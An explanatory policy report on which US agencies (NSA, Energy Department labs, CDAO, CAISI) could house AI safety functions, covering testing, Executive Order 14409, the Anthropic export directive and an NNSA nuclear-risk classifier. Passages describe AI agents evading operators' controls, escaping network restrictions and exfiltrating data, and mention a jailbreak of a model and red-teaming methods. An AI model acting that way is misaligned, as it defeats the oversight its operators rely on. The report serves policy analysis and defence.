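# Housing AI Safety Functions in Defense, Intelligence and Energy Agencies

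## What are the AI safety functions, and which agencies could house them?

AI safety functions are the tasks a government performs to find and limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable available at the time. In the United States, CAISI, a small civilian center in the Commerce Department, handles much of this work. Three security bodies could take over some or all of it: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with its national laboratories, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

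"AI safety" covers at least five jobs, and an agency that does one well may be the wrong place for another. That makes it hard to say whether defense, intelligence and energy agencies should house AI safety as a whole.

### The five functions

The best-known AI safety function is pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a directive no longer in force, President Biden (2024) told civilian testers to assess whether a model could help with offensive hacking, speed up the making of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. Testers can check for these abilities by questioning the model, giving it a practice network to break into, or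 red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm.

Securing model weights and data centers is closer to conventional security work. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying to train it. Biden listed the methods that rival states have used against American science, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. He directed the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. Open-weight models have no secret weights to guard, because anyone can download, run and modify them, though a government may still want to test them.

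Another safety function is setting test standards, because a government can't do much with test results it can't trust. Two laboratories can test the same model and get different results, so someone has to decide what counts as a fair attempt, how many attempts to make and how to report the uncertainty. In the US, this falls largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency and CAISI's parent. NIST argued in a recent document that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly state which statistical model they use to analyze the results.

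Incident response begins once something has gone wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices address AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. A developer following the practices would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents were contained before letting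 them resume work, and notify the government.

The last function is checking the AI that the government itself buys. This differs from pre-deployment testing because a model can be harmless to the public and still be a poor choice for a military planning staff. Under Biden, the civilian institute was not responsible for evaluating AI that an agency was considering for national security use, and the agency had to do that itself. For ordinary civilian purchases, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support evaluation during procurement.

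### Why safety and security call for different skills

AI safety means preventing harm from what AI systems do, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of unintended goals. AI security means protecting AI systems, their weights and their data from theft, tampering and attack. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, made a related distinction at the same NIST workshop. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) classifies unauthorized decisions, user error and data drift (when the world no longer resembles the training data) as unintentional failures, and backdoors, model extraction and data poisoning (when an attacker plants corrupt examples in the training data) as intentional ones.

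AI safety functions require different skills. Protecting model weights means anticipating an opponent, including which server a spy would try first and which employee he might bribe. Intelligence agencies have worked on problems like that for decades. Explaining why a model made an unauthorized decision may involve no opponent, and it requires knowing how training shapes behavior and how to design an experiment that can tell a real tendency from a fluke. Work on misuse also requires subject knowledge. For example, only someone who knows the relevant biology can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

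Security agencies may have some of the skills that safety work needs, though. Testing whether a model can break into a network is a safety function, since the harm would come from what the model does, but the best judge of the result is probably an experienced hacker. Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop or correct it, also calls for both safety and security specialists. According to ExecutiveGov, the October practices draw on both NIST's standard framework for cybersecurity incidents and CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. It therefore makes sense to assess expertise separately for each function.

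### The candidate hosts

The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?* describes its two missions, intercepting foreign communications and protecting the government's classified systems. The agency is thought to employ more than 30,000 people. In September 2026, Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* reported that the NSA's director planned a new organization within the agency devoted to AI. The NSA already has an AI Security Center, and under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 it uses a secret benchmark to classify frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

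The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and large stores of scientific data. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Secretary is to combine these resources into one system for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The department also includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation and so holds secrets needed for any serious test of a model's nuclear knowledge.

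The CDAO promotes the use of data and AI across the Defense Department. Of the five functions, checking purchased AI most obviously fits the CDAO, because the military is a large buyer and is responsible for what it fields.

### CAISI and the division of labor in 2024

The Biden administration established CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC report. In August 2024, the institute made research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, its first with developers, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

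Two months later, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided AI testing among agencies partly by subject and partly by how secret the work was.

| Risk under test | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAISI | NSA, through the AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA |
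| Chemical and biological | CAISI | No single lead; Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI to draw up a plan |
| AI systems acting autonomously | CAISI | No agency named |

CAISI and the NSA were therefore both to test models for hacking risks. CAISI was to run what tests it could without classified information, while the NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could accelerate offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department alone was responsible for nuclear risk. It also had 120 days to develop automated evaluations, an interface through which human experts could red-team a model, and the technical and legal means of moving companies' models quickly into secure facilities. Biden also wanted a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it at an appropriate classification level. CAISI only had to pursue tests of at least two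 frontier models within 180 days, provided the companies cooperated.

Testing AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks was harder to assign to an agency. Commerce could run the unclassified tests, but no agency had an existing claim to the classified ones, so Biden asked for a plan within 210 days and a pilot project at the Energy Department within 270. The plan had to include safeguards against the evaluations being misconstrued as the development of offensive capability, a real concern when a government lab measures how much information about making weapons an AI model can provide.

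Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, CAISI was the primary channel for telling the developer. This gave each company one main civilian contact, even when the finding came from a classified laboratory. Testing of developers' models was voluntary, including classified testing, so the memorandum gave the agencies duties but no power over the companies.

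### The 2025 mandate and the developer agreements

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes its new mandate. The center would still develop guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It would also compare American AI systems with adversaries' systems and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. In addition, it would coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies and represent American interests against what the statement calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

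Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

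The texts partly support both views. Biden had asked for unclassified tests to cover system autonomy and, where appropriate, civil rights risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The Commerce Department instead told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. That list is very different from a safety institute's agenda, so it supports Carvao's view. But the testing continued and grew, and the October 2026 practices on agents that escape their controls suggest that the center can still work on a risk its mandate no longer gives as an example.

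In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new administration's priorities, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* puts the total at five developers. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

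By then, NIST said, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total appears to include assessments of models already on the market, so it shouldn't be read as a count of pre-deployment tests, and it is a poor measure of how deep any one evaluation went. Still, the record is substantial for an office with no power to compel anyone, and anyone proposing to move the testing elsewhere has to explain what the new host would do better.

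The names changed again on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The substance did not change. The order defines the new term by reference to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, and the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older names, CAISI and AI Security Center, are easier to follow across the whole period.

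The center has also continued its work on standards under the new name. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Outside researchers can read and object to a public draft, which they could not do with a classified test.

### What makes a good host

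Six criteria help in comparing CAISI with the security agencies. Money and staff matter because developers keep releasing frontier models, and an office that loses its budget or its best people for a year will miss many of them. Expertise has to fit the particular function, so a cryptographer can't fill in for a virologist. Breadth of mission matters separately, because an agency may have people able to study a risk but no reason or authority to assign them to it.

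Disclosure concerns who sees the results. Some findings would help an attacker and should stay secret, but the public and Congress can't judge a testing program from its press releases. Civilian status alone doesn't guarantee disclosure, since CAISI has stopped its public reports. Independence concerns whether the tester has a stake in the result, as it might if it wanted to use the model or the model's most dangerous ability. Durability depends on the work's legal basis as well as on the agency that does it. Biden divided the work through a presidential memorandum, which a later president could withdraw without Congress.

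## What authority does the NSA have over frontier models?

The NSA decides which frontier models are good enough at hacking to need special handling, and it can examine the models that developers agree to share. It can't demand a model or stop a release. President Trump set these limits in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which covers commercial models. He also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 that week, which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department, however, has claimed power over releases, and used it against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

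### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. The center would combine the agency's separate AI efforts, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. MeriTalk reported that the center would draw on foreign intelligence, help develop best practices and evaluation methods for AI security, and help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property.

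Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that Nakasone put the office inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private industry and foreign partners. The office therefore belongs to the side of the NSA that protects American systems, not the side that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, gives the office's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) and among the companies that supply the military. That purpose includes no authority over models sold to the public.

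On the same page, the NSA defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It explains that this means protecting training data, models and their abilities from digital attacks, theft and damage. That is security in the ordinary sense, although "doing the wrong thing" could, taken alone, cover most of AI safety.

The center's published guidance has moved somewhat closer to safety. In April 2024 the NSA and the Defense Department issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security vendor, describes as a set of baseline security practices. The October 2026 incident practices instead cover incidents such as an agent getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data out of a system, or exploiting a vulnerability to gain access (NSA, 2026).

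Under voluntary guidance from the NSA's center, CAISI and CISA, an event is a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Such an event is a safety problem even when it looks like a break-in. The agencies advise developers to limit an agent's network access to a short list of approved destinations, and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They also ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA's center. The NSA could therefore learn about a model's misbehavior well before the model is released. Because the guidance was a joint effort, it's weak evidence that the NSA could do this work alone.

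### How Executive Order 14409 works

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3 of the order, he gave three officials 60 days to set up a process for examining advanced models: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the CISA director. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary acting through the director of NIST. Trump didn't mention CAISI, although it had already tested dozens of models.

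The three officials must develop and maintain a classified process for scoring how well AI models can hack. They may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the arrangement with developers.

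A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump's wording is imprecise. The officials are to "determine the threshold", but the NSA director is to make "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director, Defense Department officials and others. Read strictly, the director sets the threshold, and it isn't clear who applies it to each model.

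Most readers think the director does both. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold, and the law firm Ropes & Gray also describes the NSA as a gatekeeper. That reading is sensible because someone has to classify each model and Trump named no one else. The director consults the other officials, but none of them has a veto.

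A secret threshold makes planning hard for developers. Ropes & Gray point out that a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Hickok accepts that classification has a purpose, since a published benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. The government might be able to publish a threshold while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long done this, with public thresholds such as the bit length of an encryption key. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number than key length, so a public threshold for AI would probably be rougher, but developers could still use it to decide when to contact the NSA.

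A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one, though news reports often describe the window simply as 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the terms. Access is subject to protections, including for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which the officials had to work out with developers.

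The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let companies that run critical infrastructure find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. Trump also used the order to tell CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The designation is therefore partly a warning about a model and partly a way to get it to defenders.

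Trump gave no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle disagreements. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency would help decide which outside organizations get the most capable models early. Ropes & Gray warns that a company chosen as a partner could gain a commercial advantage over competitors that weren't.

Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Trump also did not include instructions for what officials should do if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

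### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. In early tests Heron finds software flaws much faster than the company's previous model. The company plans to release it to a dozen banks and power companies on March 31, and to the public on May 1.

In February the company asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The NSA needs to run its benchmark to answer, and it can't do that without some access to Heron. The process doesn't provide for this access, because the 30-day window applies to models that are already covered. The company would probably have to provide it earlier, under separate terms, so the government could have access to Heron for more than 30 days in total.

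If Heron scores below the threshold, the process ends, even if the model is dangerous in a way unrelated to hacking. If it scores above the threshold, the NSA director designates it, and the company can open the window on March 1. Officials look at what Heron can do while they and the company settle the list of partners. They might ask the company to add a hospital network, for example.

On March 20 the testers discover that Heron can break into software that many power plants use. They can tell the company, and they can also take the flaw to the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities. Trump told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with industry and with advice from the NSA and CISA. If the repair will take two months, the testers can ask the company to wait.

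The company can say no and release Heron to its partners on March 31 and to everyone else in May without breaking any rule in section 3. It could also have skipped the whole process in February.

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

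### The NSA's tasks under Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, three days after Executive Order 14409. The memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 one, so it ended the formal division of testing among CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department. The NSA's work on classified hacking tests now rests on the executive order. Trump addressed the new memorandum to the heads of more than a dozen departments and offices, but not to the Commerce Secretary.

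One of the NSA's new jobs is to help protect developers' models. Together with the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA director, working through the AI Security Center, had to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, run red-team exercises with a company, help vet its staff, and improve the physical and digital security of its data centers. The memorandum specifically mentions malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the original's answers, copying much of its ability without stealing the weights.

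This function probably suits the NSA best. A developer can hire good security engineers, but it can't spy on foreign governments for warning of an attack. The memorandum also allows for technical support like the help the NSA gives defense contractors, so the agency can build on an existing program. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that these partnerships are also voluntary.

The NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work. These include ways to confirm that a high-security system meets its requirements and continues to meet them. With other departments, they had to write a strategy for managing AI risks and a set of baseline security practices. These tasks concern the AI that military and intelligence agencies use, so they give the NSA no new authority over a model that a company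 sells only to the public.

The deadline was October 3, 2026. Two White House officials review the test methods first, and the methods are then published only "where appropriate", so the NSA could finish them without anyone outside the government knowing.

### What the government has put in place

The White House announced on August 3, 2026, that it had finished the voluntary framework. An official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government has not published the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but that does not mean they agreed to take part. Officials did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing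 framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The framework seems to cover fewer models than the order allows. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would apply only to American developers' top products. The White House also told major developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

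Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers can't take these models back once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more than it does for closed models, whose developers can still cut off users or add safeguards if testers missed something. There may be practical reasons for the exclusion. A head start for trusted partners is less useful if anyone can soon run the model without restrictions, and the White House might also want to avoid burdening open developers.

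The NSA's ambitions are broader. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, told an intelligence conference that the agency wants access to "all the models". He didn't name the companies in discussions with the NSA or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security purposes. An agency could ask for access to all the models just to give its staff good tools, so Kosiba's remark shows little about how much testing the NSA does.

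Neither the White House nor the NSA has named the developers taking part in the program, and Kosiba's comments didn't establish that it was fully running. It isn't publicly known whether the director has designated any covered frontier models. The five developers that The Decoder listed as CAISI's partners may also work with the NSA, but an agreement with CAISI doesn't show that they do.

### Is the arrangement really voluntary?

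On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the government about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both for every customer. If the NSA sent the letter, "voluntary" would be a poor description of the new program.

A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national within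 the country can count as a "deemed export".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't easily check their nationalities in an evening, so the ban on foreign users was in practice a ban on everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they now need controls for checking users' nationality.

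Lutnick didn't give a reason for the letter. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive had told officials that one of the company's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The worry was that criminals could use the jailbreak to carry out cyberattacks.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the administration gave no public explanation when it imposed the restriction, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

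Lutnick relied on export controls, which *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies as the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules under a 2018 law. The letter cited provisions on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

Reddie explains that Congress and earlier administrations designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States while people abroad sent questions to the model and received answers. The Commerce Department treated this access as an export, but Reddie considers the legal question unsettled.

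On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the restriction, allowing a list of companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

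"Approve" is an odd word to use four weeks after the president ruled out mandatory preclearance, but the two actions are legally compatible. The president's clause against preclearance covers only what section 3 of the order authorizes, and section 5 preserves any authority that a department already has by law. Commerce's export powers, whatever their extent, come from an act of Congress. The clause keeps the NSA's program from becoming a licensing system, but it doesn't stop other parts of the government from requiring a license.

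The NSA's program is voluntary under Trump's order, but a developer can't ignore a letter from Commerce. If NSA testers found a serious flaw during the 30-day window, Commerce could use the finding as grounds for an export restriction, unless the confidentiality terms, which the government hasn't published, prevented the NSA from sharing it. Lutnick's June 26 letter also used the order's phrase "trusted partners", but he chose those partners under export law rather than through the NSA's process.

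De Mooy argues that this pressure was already affecting companies' behavior over the summer. She cites the Anthropic shutdown and OpenAI's two-week limit on access to GPT-5.6, and suggests that developers comply because resisting would hurt them more. That is a plausible inference about their motives, but a developer might also cooperate because it wants the NSA's help against spies or wants the agency as a customer.

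Anthropic's case also gives developers a reason to doubt that cooperating with the government will benefit them. The company worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before releasing the model, but Commerce restricted it anyway. In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress set up a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected more to Commerce's improvised approach than to government control itself.

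None of these accounts shows that the NSA asked for the restriction. Defense One reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. This suggests that Commerce either didn't consult the NSA closely or gave its needs little weight.

### Proposals to give the NSA more power

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Their bill would turn the NSA's voluntary review into a legal requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would then have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after substantial modifications.

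The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could get 30 more. It would look for chemical, biological and radiological weapons risks as well as hacking, so its reviewers would need expertise that the current order doesn't call for. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. In the Heron example, the company could no longer refuse to wait for the repair. The NSA couldn't delay a release indefinitely, because the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

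A narrower Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would not affect model releases. It would require the NSA to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against foreign theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The AI Security Center already does similar work under a presidential memorandum, and the bill would require it by statute. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Until Congress passes it or a similar bill, the NSA can examine only the models that developers choose to bring to it.

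## What can the Energy Department's laboratories test that others cannot?

The Energy Department's laboratories can check a model's answers against real nuclear weapons secrets. American developers can't do that on their own, and CAISI would need the department's help. The laboratories also have very large computers, some on classified networks, and testbeds for AI that helps run the power grid, but another organization could build something similar with enough money.

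### Why nuclear risk is a special case

If a model explained how to make part of a nuclear weapon, a physicist at an AI company could probably tell whether the explanation sounded plausible. To know whether it would work, he would have to compare it with designs that have worked, which the government keeps secret.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes this secrecy unusually strict. Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Certain information about nuclear weapons, which the Act calls restricted data, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, explain that people can face fines and prison for communicating restricted data when they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. A developer therefore can't lawfully keep an answer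 key for testing its model without government clearance. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may also be restricted data.

That could happen even if the model learned only from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had published together before. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat a model's output the same way.

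OpenAI's tests of deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, suggest how much a developer can learn without access to nuclear secrets. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions whose answers weren't online. One set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 harder questions on subjects such as sabotage, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, and the tool answered 74 percent of them correctly. OpenAI believed the tool couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But the company had used no classified information or restricted data, and it acknowledged that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

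The 74 percent is hard to interpret for the same reason. Unclassified questions can't show whether a model that has absorbed most of the published material would fail at the secret steps or work them out by reasoning.

Some nuclear risks have little to do with weapons design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts, who were most worried about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The forum's *Research Update* (2026) suggests that a model could help an attacker by piecing together public details of a site's layout and suppliers, planning the attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive the staff. Researchers can study some of these risks without access to weapons secrets, although many details of how facilities protect themselves are also sensitive or classified.

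The experts also thought that the main obstacle for a malicious actor was getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than learning how to use it. If so, the government might gain more from testing the fences, guards and computer networks at nuclear sites than from testing models. This is a good argument about terrorists, who would have to steal the material, but a weaker one about governments that already have it or can make it, because they might benefit a lot from help with the design. Only someone with access to real designs can judge how much a model would help.

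### How the NNSA tested Claude

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse the model to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA's specialists couldn't share secret information with Anthropic, so they tested the model themselves in a top secret environment. Anthropic worked with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

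The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work. Outsiders therefore don't know whether either model gave a dangerous answer, how often the testers tried, or how closely their attempts resembled a determined adversary's.

After a year of red-teaming for dangerous answers, the NNSA and Anthropic shifted to looking for dangerous users. They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because a physics student and a would-be bomb maker may begin with the same questions.

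Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a safeguard without exchanging their secrets. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to list indicators that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, so they could learn to recognize a worrying conversation without learning the correct answers to weapons questions.

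Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They couldn't give their users' conversations to a national security agency, so they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated new ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

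This way of working may be more valuable than the classifier itself. The NNSA turned classified knowledge into something a private company could use, and a similar exchange could work for other kinds of secrets. But the NNSA's exchange depended on officials who understood both the weapons and the model well enough to know what they could safely write down.

### What the classifier's scores mean

The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These are good results, but they don't measure how well the classifier works on real conversations.

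The three figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The overall accuracy depends on this mix, so the same classifier would have scored 97.4 percent if half the prompts had been harmful.

Eighty harmless prompts are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. That uncertainty matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are dangerous. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten of them, but if it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, Anthropic would have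 to sort through about 1,000 false alarms.

Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic cleared them with another tool, which provides more context by summarizing many flagged conversations together. That's a sensible remedy, but it makes the classifier's result depend on a second system whose error rate Anthropic didn't report.

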